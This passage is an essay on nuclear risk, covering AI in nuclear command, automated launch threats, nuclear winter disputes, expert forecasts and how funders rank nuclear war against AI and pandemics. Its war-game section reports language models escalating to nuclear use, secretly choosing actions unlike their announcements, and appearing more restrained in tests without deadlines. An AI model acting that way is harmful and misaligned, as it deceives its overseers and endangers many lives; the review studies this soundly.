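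Siegmann cites the continuing American allegations against Russia, Iran and North Korea as evidence that nuclear threats have a poor record. The allegations show at most that nuclear threats have not stopped states from developing biological weapons. The threats are meant to stop states from using these weapons, and no government is known to have made a large biological attack on a nuclear-armed state.

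With better protection, a less credible nuclear threat can also be enough to deter an attack. In the earlier example, if protection reduced the attacker's expected gain from 100 to 20, a 0.2 per cent chance of nuclear retaliation would deter it. A government that improved its defences could therefore drop or soften its nuclear threat with less risk. Kimball, in Arms Control Today, wants the nuclear powers to agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack, which would end threats of nuclear retaliation for non-nuclear attacks.

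### How far AI has entered nuclear operations

Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, judge that nuclear uses of AI are "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon. The Pentagon is working on AI to protect nuclear command and control from hackers, but gives priority to planning, intelligence analysis, conventional operations and office work. In the war with Iran, it used AI mainly to support intelligence analysis and planning. Kimball gives a more alarming account, describing the American, Chinese and Russian militaries as racing to put AI into nuclear command systems as well as conventional ones. Scharre and Depp are more specific about the United States, though secrecy would hide much of the evidence they would need.

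No government is known to be preparing to let a language model launch nuclear weapons. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* gives two technical reasons for caution. An enemy could try to deceive the system with false data, a long-unsolved problem, and there are no records of nuclear wars to train it on. Law and diplomacy also discourage it. The American defence law for 2025 calls for keeping a human in the loop, and in November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans must keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons.

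Scharre and Depp call the agreement with China a valuable first step, with much work left to do. Sources disagree on how widely other governments share the commitment. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, including Russia, as having promised human control in some form, while Schwartz and Horowitz say that Russia has made no such pledge. Kimball argues that even a clear promise may mean little because governments have not agreed on a definition of human control or a way to verify it. The broader understanding on military AI that Trump and Xi reportedly reached in Shenzhen has the same weakness.

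Computers can also influence what the human believes without breaking these promises. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. Its operators fed it mostly evidence that fitted their existing fears. A person still controlled every weapon, but according to Schwartz and Horowitz, this bias contributed to the war scare of 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces during a NATO exercise.

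### Whether AI would make warning more accurate

The strongest argument for using AI in nuclear operations is that it could improve early warning. AI can combine satellite and radar data faster than people can, which might reduce false alarms and make a real attack harder to miss. Earlier, more reliable warnings would give leaders more time to think. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) notes that the benefit would be smaller against an enemy with few missiles, because there would be less data to process.

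The benefit also depends on how people treat the new system. Under pressure, people often trust a machine over their own judgement, a tendency called automation bias. But Petrov recognised the false alarm of 1983, partly because Soviet radars had not detected the missiles that the satellites reported. Scharre and Depp's 2024 article in War on the Rocks uses his case to show the value of a person who understands the context.

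Suppose a warning system produces ten false alarms in a decade and officers catch 99 per cent of them. On average, 0.1 false alarms a decade reach the country's leaders as apparent attacks. Now suppose AI reduces the false alarms to one, but officers trust the system so much that they catch only 80 per cent. The average rises to 0.2, so twice as many false alarms reach leaders even though the system produces a tenth as many. In this example, AI helps only if officers catch more than 90 per cent of false alarms.

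Training could keep officers sceptical, though it is difficult to practise for an event that may happen once in a career. Kimball proposes technical talks on automated "firebreaks", which would block AI-enabled actions that could lead to nuclear escalation.

### Letting a computer carry out the threat

Some governments might want less human control over nuclear weapons because it could make their threats more believable. The Soviet Dead Hand system partly automated retaliation. Once leaders had activated it, sensors monitored Soviet territory for the radiation, ground shock and air pressure of a nuclear explosion. If they detected one and the system had lost contact with the leadership, it gave launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. Two American writers, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, have argued that the United States needs a similar system to guarantee retaliation.

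Schwartz and Horowitz worry about a more aggressive use of automated nuclear launch. A Russian threat to start a nuclear war over Estonia is hard to believe because carrying it out could destroy Russia too. A computer programmed to launch would do so regardless of that risk. By handing it the decision, Putin would resemble a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window, leaving the other driver to avoid the crash.

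Their experiment therefore included two explicit threats. In the human version, Putin would decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. In the automated version, Russian AI would launch one if it detected a NATO missile launch or the deployment of strike aircraft. Participants were told in both cases that British and American intelligence had confirmed the order. For the first group of citizens, a sentence also stated whether Putin or a computer would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence for the second group and the MPs, which made the two versions more alike. Each citizen saw one version, and the MPs saw both in random order.

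| Effect of automation, compared with the human version | 800 citizens, 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, 2024 | 117 MPs, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance that Russia would carry out the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | 0.6 points higher (not significant) |
| Willingness to cross Putin's red line | Lower; 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% | Lower (not significant) | About 9 points lower |
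| Perceived chance of accidental nuclear use | Over 13 points higher | Higher | 1.6 points higher (not significant) |

Automation made the threat more credible to citizens but not to MPs, yet MPs were more clearly inclined to back down. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a computer was in charge, and so more anxious to avoid the worst outcome. An automated threat might also have given them a better excuse to offer voters. In their August 2026 summary, Schwartz and Horowitz write without qualification that automated threats were more credible and more effective, but in the paper they call the evidence "somewhat inconsistent".

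The nine-point fall among MPs represents ten or eleven people. It is also probably larger than a real government could achieve, because the experiment removed any doubt that the system was switched on. A real opponent might suspect a bluff, and a government could not safely demonstrate the system.

The machine would also endanger the country that owned it. If automation lowered the chance of NATO intervention by nine percentage points and Russia valued staying unopposed at 100, the gain would be worth 9. If Russia valued avoiding an accidental launch at 10,000, an added accident risk of 0.09 percentage points during the crisis would cancel that gain. A cautious leader would reject that trade-off, but one who expected to lose power might accept it.

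### Language models in simulated crises

A more immediate possibility is that leaders keep the decision but ask AI for advice. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the national leaders themselves in 21 games between two invented nuclear powers. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. They had 30 options, from surrender to all-out nuclear war. A random accident sometimes replaced a model's choice with a more violent one.

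Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, report that tactical nuclear use, meaning limited strikes short of all-out war, occurred in 95 per cent of the games played by AI models. When one side crossed that threshold, the other de-escalated only 18 per cent of the time. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the other two cases happened because the accident rule escalated a choice by GPT-5.2.

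GPT-5.2 crossed the tactical threshold in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. A safety test without time pressure could therefore have made the model look much more restrained than it was. Payne could not fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the rest of the scenario, because no scenario was run both with and without one.

Jensen and colleagues, from a Washington think tank and the data company Scale AI, tested eight models on 151 scenarios written by experts. In each scenario, the model advised a named country by choosing from a fixed list of options. They varied the country and wording to produce 9,514 prompts, and each model answered each prompt five times. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, no model chose nuclear use more than 2 per cent of the time, but nuclear threats made up between 8 and 22 per cent of answers.

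The same model often gave different advice when asked again. It gave the same answer all five times for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts, and for 24 per cent it chose a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. Models also chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use more often when advising North Korea (31 per cent of the time) than when advising the United States (about 10 per cent). Some of that gap may be reasonable, because countries have different nuclear doctrines.

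Repeated decisions explain part of the difference between the two studies' results. Payne's games averaged about 31 decisions each. If a model had a 2 per cent chance of using a nuclear weapon at each decision, independently of the others, nuclear use would occur in about 47 per cent of games. The rest of the difference is probably because Payne's models were competing to win against an opponent that could punish restraint, whereas Jensen and colleagues' models answered one question and were not shown the consequences.

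Neither study shows how a president advised by AI would act. Panda and Reddie stress that games between language models provide evidence about the models, not about human behaviour. Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, used only English, and did not let the models ask for more information or propose a private negotiation. Payne ran only 21 games and gave the leaders personalities, including one that was tolerant of risk.

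People also escalate in war games. In *Out of the Loop*, Schwartz and Horowitz describe games that Jacquelyn Schneider and two colleagues ran with officers, officials and academics from many countries. Some groups had a secret way to hack the enemy's nuclear command system. In one scenario, between 11 and 21 per cent of those groups launched a nuclear attack.

The cause of the models' escalation is also unclear. In *Shall we play a game?*, Payne (2026) collected about 780,000 words of the models' reasoning to study why they chose their actions, but a model's stated reason may not be what produced its choice. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) ran their own game between two nuclear-armed countries with a border dispute, and they argue that nobody yet knows why models escalate. If the cause is the way a game rewards winning, designers can change it, but if it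 is something the models learned in training, it may also affect their advice in a real crisis.

### Human judgement under pressure

The safety of keeping a person in charge of nuclear decisions depends on that person's judgement. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that present AI could contribute to a nuclear war by amplifying human blind spots, speeding up escalation and overwhelming leaders with information. One such blind spot is psychic numbing, the tendency to feel less as the number of victims grows. A leader may find a million deaths harder to imagine than one, and seeing estimates on a screen does not make it easier.

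*When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026) reports survey experiments with nearly 3,000 Americans in which psychic numbing and similar biases increased support for nuclear strikes, especially among people with strong punitive attitudes. Even opponents of nuclear weapons became more accepting of their use as the expected number of American military deaths rose. The size of the effect may be different for a president, who is under more pressure than survey respondents but also knows more and is responsible for the result.

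More information can make these problems worse. Arithmetic of Compassion's *The Effects of Psychological Biases and Social Media on Nuclear War Decisions* summarises an earlier argument by Slovic and Lin that social media spreads unchecked claims quickly during a crisis. AI could add convincing forgeries. It could also sort reliable reports from rumours, but a leader with ten minutes to decide would have no time to check the results. Errors are hardest to correct when time is very short. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy scholar quoted in Jacobs's *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, expects military planners to have stronger incentives to rely on AI under the same conditions.

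### Bracken's second nuclear age

Paul Bracken, an emeritus professor at Yale, thinks these dangers have causes that no single policy can remove. In *An AI-Driven Second Nuclear Age* (2026), he predicts that the world will become more dangerous over the next 15 years, "perhaps unacceptably so", for three structural reasons. AI is connecting new weapons such as drones, cyberweapons and space systems. Nuclear weapons have returned to the centre of strategic competition, including for smaller powers. Economic power and advanced technology have also spread to countries that used to have little of either.

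Bracken expects AI to spill over into nuclear forces and strategy whether or not governments intend it, partly because it helps armed forces track mobile targets. He compares this to an American car insurer's phone app that can tell from a car's movement whether a parent or a teenager is driving. Armed forces could combine phone data, satellite images and other records to follow missiles, ships or groups of leaders. A system built for conventional war could then threaten nuclear forces too, even if the Pentagon gave nuclear AI a low priority.

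He also argues that technological advantages are uncertain at first and rarely last, because rivals copy them or find counters. This makes permanent dominance less likely, which is reassuring for deterrence in the long run. But a temporary advantage can create pressure to use it. Suppose a state thinks it has a 0.9 chance of disarming its rival this year and expects that to fall to 0.3 next year. If retaliation would do it 1,000 units of harm and striking has no other downside, the gain from a successful strike must exceed about 111 to justify attacking this year, and about 2,333 next year. A gain of 500 would therefore justify attacking only this year. A 0.9 chance is far-fetched against Russia, though less so against North Korea.

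## Reasons to keep nuclear risk on priority lists, and reasons to lower it

Charities and career advisers have to decide whether to direct more money and able graduates to nuclear risk or to something else. Some now rank AI and engineered pandemics higher, for reasons that have little to do with whether nuclear deterrence still works.

### How the rankings work

The careers charity 80,000 Hours compares problems by scale, neglectedness and solvability. For a risk, scale is the harm it would do multiplied by its probability. A problem is neglected if few people work on it and it gets little money. Solvability, which funders often call tractability, is how much progress extra effort would bring.

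Neglect matters because the first people to work on a problem usually take the best opportunities. Suppose every doubling of spending cuts a risk by 5 per cent. The next cut would take another $30 million in a field that receives $30 million a year, and another $1 billion in a field that receives $1 billion. If the two risks are equally large, a dollar does about 33 times as much good in the smaller field.

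The method gives rough answers. 80,000 Hours is fairly sure its own ordering is wrong in places, and says the ordering depends on values, such as how much weight to give future generations.

### Smoke, cold and famine

A single 800-kiloton warhead, a common size on Russian long-range missiles, could kill up to two million people in New York, according to a simulation in 80,000 Hours' *Nuclear weapons*. Nuclear winter could kill many more, including people in countries that took no part in the war. Soot from burning cities falls or washes out fairly quickly if it stays in the lower atmosphere, but a very intense fire can push it into the stratosphere, above the weather, where it can block sunlight for years.

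Researchers disagree about how much the world would cool even after the India–Pakistan war of 100 small warheads from which Baum derived his limit. The climate scientists Alan Robock and Brian Toon find that it would cool by about 1 to 2°C for three to ten years. A team at Los Alamos National Laboratory, led by Jon Reisner, finds cooling of 0 to 0.5°C, mostly near the poles. 80,000 Hours guesses that the answer lies between the two but thinks either could be right.

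The researcher Luisa Rodriguez reviewed the studies linking smoke to famine and found that cooling of more than 1°C might kill around one billion people, and cooling of about 4°C around eight billion. The second figure is nearly everyone alive, which seems inconsistent with models in which much of the southern hemisphere survives even a very large war. One study found that New Zealand could probably still feed itself after such a war. Luke Oman, who worked with Robock on a 2007 study, estimated that the chance of human extinction in its scenario of 150 million tonnes of soot was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000.

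Neither camp is obviously neutral. Robock or Toon helped write six of the nine published papers that estimate the cooling. The US departments of energy and defence paid for the study by Los Alamos, which built the first atomic bomb. A separate team that broadly agreed with Robock and Toon in 2016 had funding from Swedish Physicians against Nuclear Weapons. Longterm Wiki's *Rutgers University — Nuclear Conflict Climate Modeling (2020)* records a $3 million grant for Robock and Toon's research from Open Philanthropy, a large American funder now called Coefficient Giving. These connections are a reason to check each team's assumptions, but they can't show which model is right.

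At Congress's request for an independent review, the National Academies produced *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee described four wars for future researchers to model, with 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and one. It ran no climate models and did not consider fallout, so the report offers no new estimate of cooling or deaths. *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as still divided after the report appeared.

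The review is more useful for explaining the disagreement. The committee found especially large uncertainty about fires and their smoke, and about how societies would respond. Past city fires may be a poor guide to fires in modern cities, which are built from different materials, and nobody knows how rubble would burn. Many older studies assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than states now have, and some assumed that a country would fire its whole arsenal, when about half is more likely. Correcting these assumptions suggests less smoke than the older studies assumed. But crops and ecosystems would have almost no time to adapt to sudden cooling, and few models account for that.

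The amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere depends on how much material there is to burn, what share of it burns, how much soot it gives off and how much of that soot rises high enough. Small uncertainties in these factors compound quickly. If each could be half or double the best guess, the highest estimate is 256 times the lowest. The committee wants several teams to run the same scenarios through different models, as climate scientists do for global warming, to see which assumptions cause the differences in their results.

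If Los Alamos is right, a large nuclear war might not starve distant countries, but warheads falling on cities would still kill tens of millions of people directly. The dispute over smoke therefore matters a lot for estimates of extinction and global famine, but much less for whether nuclear war belongs among the worst things that could happen this century.

### How likely a large nuclear war is

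The largest survey of specialists on this question comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions. In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked experts and "superforecasters" how likely nuclear weapons were to kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period before 2045. The experts had at least five years of relevant work experience, or two years and a graduate degree. The superforecasters had outperformed other people in earlier forecasting tournaments.

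| Group | People | Median forecast | Range of the middle half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear experts | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| American public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% |

The experts' median forecast works out to a risk of 0.24 per cent a year over about 21 years, and the superforecasters' to 0.05 per cent. Neither group deserves automatic preference. People who worry about nuclear war may be more likely to choose a career studying it, which would raise the experts' figure. The superforecasters earned their reputation mostly on questions about the next one to six months, and Williams and colleagues acknowledge that there is little evidence that anyone can forecast well over decades.

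Forecasters with good records can disagree far more than these medians suggest. In March 2022, eight of them estimated the chance of dying in the following month from a Russian nuclear explosion over London. Their estimates ranged from 1 in 5,000 to 1 in 20 billion, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (2025).

Forecasts can also be confusing because they define the event differently. The probability of any nuclear attack should be much higher than that of one that kills 10 million people. In a 2005 survey of 79 specialists for the American senator Richard Lugar, the median estimate of the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years was 20 per cent. No attack occurred, an outcome with an 80 per cent chance under that median forecast. 80,000 Hours puts the chance of a nuclear war of any size in the next 100 years at 20 to 50 per cent.

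The survey also shows what participants think drives the risk. The median participant would triple their forecast of nuclear risk if Russia and the United States began fighting. The median expert put the chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030 at 25 per cent, and would roughly double their nuclear risk forecast if it happened. But the median participant would not change their forecast if missile submarines became easier to detect. This counts somewhat against the claim that better sensors would make war much more likely. However, a submarine that is easier to detect may still be very hard to destroy, and the question did not cover an AI that could find every submarine at once.

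Participants answered the survey between March and August 2024, before New START expired and before the recent wars involving Iran. The abstract in the Belfer Center's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* gives the same medians from the same survey, so it does not update them.

### What extra money could buy

Williams and colleagues also asked about policies to reduce the risk. The favourite was a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, followed by "failsafe reviews", in which each state looks for ways it might use nuclear weapons by accident or mistake. The median expert thought six policies together, including these two, would halve the risk of a catastrophe. Superforecasters expected a cut of 42 per cent.

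Their answers allow a rough estimate of value for money. The median expert thought the network would cut the risk by 25 per cent, and that spending $500 million to promote it would raise the chance of its adoption from 15 to 25 per cent. Multiplying the 5 per cent risk by the 25 per cent cut and the 10-point rise in the chance of adoption gives a 1 in 800 chance of preventing a catastrophe. If the catastrophe killed 10 million people, the minimum to count as one, the spending would save 12,500 lives on average, at $40,000 each.

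The superforecasters' medians were a 1 per cent risk, a 15 per cent cut and an 8-point gain, which imply about $417,000 per life. Both costs are much higher than the $3,000 for which the charity evaluator GiveWell thinks a child's life can be saved. But if the catastrophe killed a billion people, they would fall to about $400 and $4,200. These figures are illustrative, because medians from separate questions cannot strictly be multiplied. They show that the unsettled science of smoke can determine whether nuclear work saves lives at a lower cost than malaria work.

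Extra work on nuclear risk can also do damage, as 80,000 Hours warns. A clumsy campaign, for instance, could make one side in a dispute feel less secure.

### Funding since MacArthur left

The MacArthur Foundation, an American charity, made roughly $100 million in nuclear grants between 2015 and 2020. In 2021 it announced a last round of about $30 million and said it would leave the field when those grants ended in 2023. Its goal was to end the production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminate the stockpiles by 2025. The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* reports that the board saw evidence of its grantees' influence but no longer saw a way to reach that goal. MacArthur therefore left because of tractability, not because it had concluded that the danger was small. An evaluation published by the foundation judged that it had left "at a sensitive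 moment".

Philanthropic funding had already begun to fall. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on a forecasting site, lists yearly totals that rose from $45.9 million in 2016 to $83.7 million in 2018, then fell to $27.2 million in 2021. A few large grants can change these totals a lot, so comparing with the 2018 peak may exaggerate the decline. Toma (2022) expected MacArthur's exit to leave a gap of about $5 million a year, after allowing for new funders.

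Some of those funders have since combined their money. The Carnegie Corporation's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced* (2025) reports a pledge of up to $10.2 million from Carnegie, Founders Pledge, Longview Philanthropy, PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. If they spend it all over two years, it would roughly match the $5 million a year Toma thought would be missing. But some of these funders already supported nuclear work, so not all of the money is new.

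The first open call drew nearly 500 applications, and the consortium chose 12 projects worth $5.44 million, according to the Carnegie Corporation (2026). Longview's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* values the promising proposals at more than $68 million, about twelve times what the consortium awarded. Longview is raising money for this work, so it has an interest in calling proposals promising, but the figures suggest a new donor would find projects to support. The Carnegie Corporation's *Second Call for Proposals* (2026) followed in April.

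Whether nuclear risk is neglected depends on how one counts government spending. 80,000 Hours guesses that governments spend about $10 billion a year on reducing nuclear risk, mostly on keeping weapons away from new states and terrorists. It treats that $10 billion as equivalent to $1 billion of well-aimed spending. Charitable funding is about $30 million. In the earlier doubling example, a dollar is 33 times as valuable if the starting total is $30 million rather than $1 billion.

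The smaller number is more relevant for work that governments cannot easily do themselves, such as unofficial talks between American experts or former officials and their counterparts in rival countries. Retired diplomats can suggest ideas more freely than serving ones. Founders Pledge's *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* estimates that charities spend only $1 million to $4 million a year on such talks. The larger number is the right one for work on warning systems or warhead safety, because only governments can carry it out.

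### Why AI and pandemics might rank higher

The main argument for lowering nuclear risk on priority lists is that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction. 80,000 Hours' *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)* compares two imagined nuclear wars, one that kills 99 per cent of people before civilisation recovers and one that kills everyone. The second is about 1 per cent worse if only people alive today count, but vastly worse if everyone who might have lived later counts too. A funder who accepts this reasoning will care most about the risks most likely to leave no survivors, and 80,000 Hours puts the chance that nuclear war causes extinction or some other permanent loss of humanity's potential at only around 1 in 10,000.

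Experts and superforecasters in a 2022 tournament also thought AI roughly five times as likely as nuclear war to end humanity, though the two groups disagreed greatly about the size of both risks. The median expert gave a 0.55 per cent chance that nuclear war would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.07 per cent. For extinction caused by AI, Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* reports medians of 3 per cent and 0.38 per cent from the same tournament.

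Both groups also underestimated how fast AI would improve. For advances that later happened, the experts had given an average probability of 24.6 per cent and the superforecasters 9.7 per cent. Faster progress leaves less time to make AI safe, though it does not prove that AI is more dangerous. States have had eight decades to learn how to handle nuclear weapons, whereas the rules and habits for advanced AI are still forming, and early work may shape them for a long time.

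A similar argument supports ranking engineered pandemics above nuclear risk. 80,000 Hours thinks a pandemic that kills more than 100 million people is about as likely over the next century as a large nuclear war. It ranks pandemics higher because an engineered one could kill over 90 per cent of humanity. It also considers pandemic risk unusually solvable. Monitoring waste water could reveal a new disease early, and better masks and cleaner indoor air could slow its spread whatever the pathogen. No equivalent measures reduce nuclear risk without the consent of a nuclear-armed government.

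Neglect is a weaker reason to lower the priority of nuclear risk. 80,000 Hours estimates that charitable spending on preventing pandemics is $1 billion a year. Founders Pledge, counting only catastrophic pandemics, puts it at tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions. Both estimates probably exceed the roughly $30 million for nuclear risk. AI is harder to compare. 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide work on reducing its risks, and a crude calculation in its nuclear profile gives about 20,000 for nuclear risk, nearly all paid by governments.

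People who give future generations little weight have less reason to distinguish a catastrophe that kills 99 per cent of people from one that kills everyone. They may care more that nuclear arsenals already exist and have come close to being used several times. 80,000 Hours replies that AI and pandemics would plausibly remain the top priorities even on this view if human-level AI arrives by about 2030, because of the threat to people alive today. That reply depends on a forecast about AI, so someone who doubts the forecast can reasonably rank nuclear war higher.

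AI risk and nuclear risk also overlap. 80,000 Hours includes among the dangers of AI the possibility that Russia threatens to attack the United States to avoid being left behind permanently. If a funder counts a resulting nuclear war as an AI risk, AI risk looks larger and nuclear risk looks smaller, although the death toll would be the same. Preventing that war might also require work that nuclear specialists already do, such as keeping rival officials in contact during a crisis.

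### What four organisations do now

80,000 Hours has ranked AI and pandemics as its top problems since 2016. In 2025, it announced in *Updates to our list of the world’s most pressing problems* that it would treat nuclear weapons as part of great power conflict, because the most worrying wars between great powers would involve them. By March 2026, great power conflict ranked below AI takeover, AI-enabled seizures of power and pandemics, but above factory farming, global health and climate change. *Great power conflict problem profile summary and highlights* adds that progress on this problem seems hard and that it is less neglected than some others.

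80,000 Hours has lowered nuclear risk relative to AI in its ranking, but still recommends nuclear work. The charity decided in April 2025 to concentrate on AI, and it warns that its views on other problems are unlikely to stay up to date. Its nuclear profile still treats New START as being in force. Its present ranking is therefore weak evidence about how nuclear danger has changed since 2024.

Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs on giving, keeps nuclear risk in a portfolio with AI and biosecurity. It believes handling all three requires cooperation between great powers. According to its *2025 Impact Report*, its catastrophic risks fund granted $1.68 million to ten projects that year, with about two-fifths of the money going to projects mainly about nuclear risk. The fund's largest grant, $400,000, went to research on how to end a nuclear war once it has begun. Another $250,000 went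 to talks between American, Russian and Chinese experts, and $40,000 went to contacts among nuclear specialists.

Longview Philanthropy runs a separate fund for nuclear weapons policy. The first interest it lists is how AI-enabled targeting, space systems and missile defence affect deterrence, and the second is what arms control could look like after New START. Longview therefore treats progress in AI as a reason to do more nuclear work.

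Coefficient Giving is much larger. Longterm Wiki reports that it has directed over $4 billion in grants since 2014, and that it changed its name from Open Philanthropy in November 2025, when it opened 13 funds to other donors. Its main areas include AI safety and pandemic preparedness. Under its old name it supported nuclear research, including the climate modelling by Robock and Toon and the survey by Williams and colleagues. This support shows an interest in measuring nuclear risk, but not how Coefficient Giving ranks that risk against AI.

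### Falling in rank without shrinking

A danger can move down a list because others have grown. In this invented example, nothing about nuclear war changes between the two years.

| Risk | Deaths if it happens | Yearly chance, 2020 | Expected yearly deaths, 2020 | Yearly chance, 2030 | Expected yearly deaths, 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | 500 million | 0.2% | 1 million | 0.2% | 1 million |
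| AI catastrophe | 8 billion | 0.01% | 800,000 | 0.05% | 4 million |
| Engineered pandemic | 1 billion | 0.05% | 500,000 | 0.2% | 2 million |

Nuclear war falls from first place to last, and from 43 per cent of the total expected harm to 14 per cent. Yet its expected toll is still a million deaths a year. A project that was worth funding in 2020 because it saved lives cheaply would save just as many in 2030, but a funder with a fixed budget may now have a better use for the money.

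The larger danger in the table may not be the better one to fund, because a funder needs to compare how much each grant would reduce the risk. Suppose $100 million would cut the nuclear risk by 5 per cent for a year, but the AI risk by only 1 per cent because AI safety already has plenty of money and too few good projects. The nuclear grant would prevent 50,000 expected deaths and the AI grant 40,000, although the AI risk is four times as large. If the AI grant cut the risk by 2 per cent instead, it would prevent 80,000.

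A million expected deaths a year is a defensible estimate for nuclear war, but it is far from settled. 80,000 Hours guesses that there is about a 1 in 10 chance of a nuclear catastrophe killing over a tenth of humanity by 2100, which implies at least 80 million expected deaths, or about a million a year. A commenter on *Nuclear weapons problem profile*, a forum version of the 80,000 Hours profile, gives an estimate equivalent to about 110,000 a year. The choice between these estimates could move nuclear war up or down a priority list even if the risk itself hasn't changed.

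### If another threat did replace nuclear deterrence

Even if governments came to rely on biological weapons or AI to deter attack, their nuclear warheads would remain dangerous until they were dismantled, because they could still go off by accident or be fired by mistake. In 1961, two nuclear bombs fell from an American aircraft over North Carolina, and five of the six safety devices on one of them failed. In 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of a Soviet submarine that had lost radio contact thought war might have begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, a more senior officer who happened to be aboard, refused.

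Even a new deterrent that halved the yearly risk of nuclear war would leave a substantial risk. At the experts' median estimate of 0.24 per cent a year, the chance of a nuclear catastrophe over a century is about 22 per cent. Halving the yearly risk would still leave a chance of more than 11 per cent. A deterrent based on disease would also add the risk of an accidental release.

Replacement would reduce nuclear danger much more if it led to disarmament, but the cuts would have to be very deep. Removing 90 per cent of today's warheads would leave about 1,200, twelve times as many as in the India–Pakistan scenario, and most would be far more powerful. A cautious person might want to go as low as Baum's limit of about 50 small weapons worldwide. When 80,000 Hours compiled its profile, forecasters on the website Metaculus gave a 20 per cent chance of there being fewer than 50 nuclear weapons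 by 2075, and a 10 per cent chance of there being more than 500,000.

Taking nuclear war off a list of global dangers would therefore require verified cuts to about that level and confidence that nobody could rebuild quickly in a crisis. Proof that smoke causes little cooling would justify ranking nuclear war lower, since it would remove most of the risk of worldwide famine. The direct deaths would still keep it on the list. A longer peace would justify very little change in its ranking, for the same reason that the past 70 years cannot rule out a substantial yearly risk.

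A charity can stop working on nuclear risk on weaker grounds than these. It may lack expertise, or may find that its grants change nothing, as MacArthur came to believe about its own goal. Either is a good reason for one organisation to leave the work to others, but not if every organisation reasons the same way. Neither reason applies to the nine governments that own the weapons.
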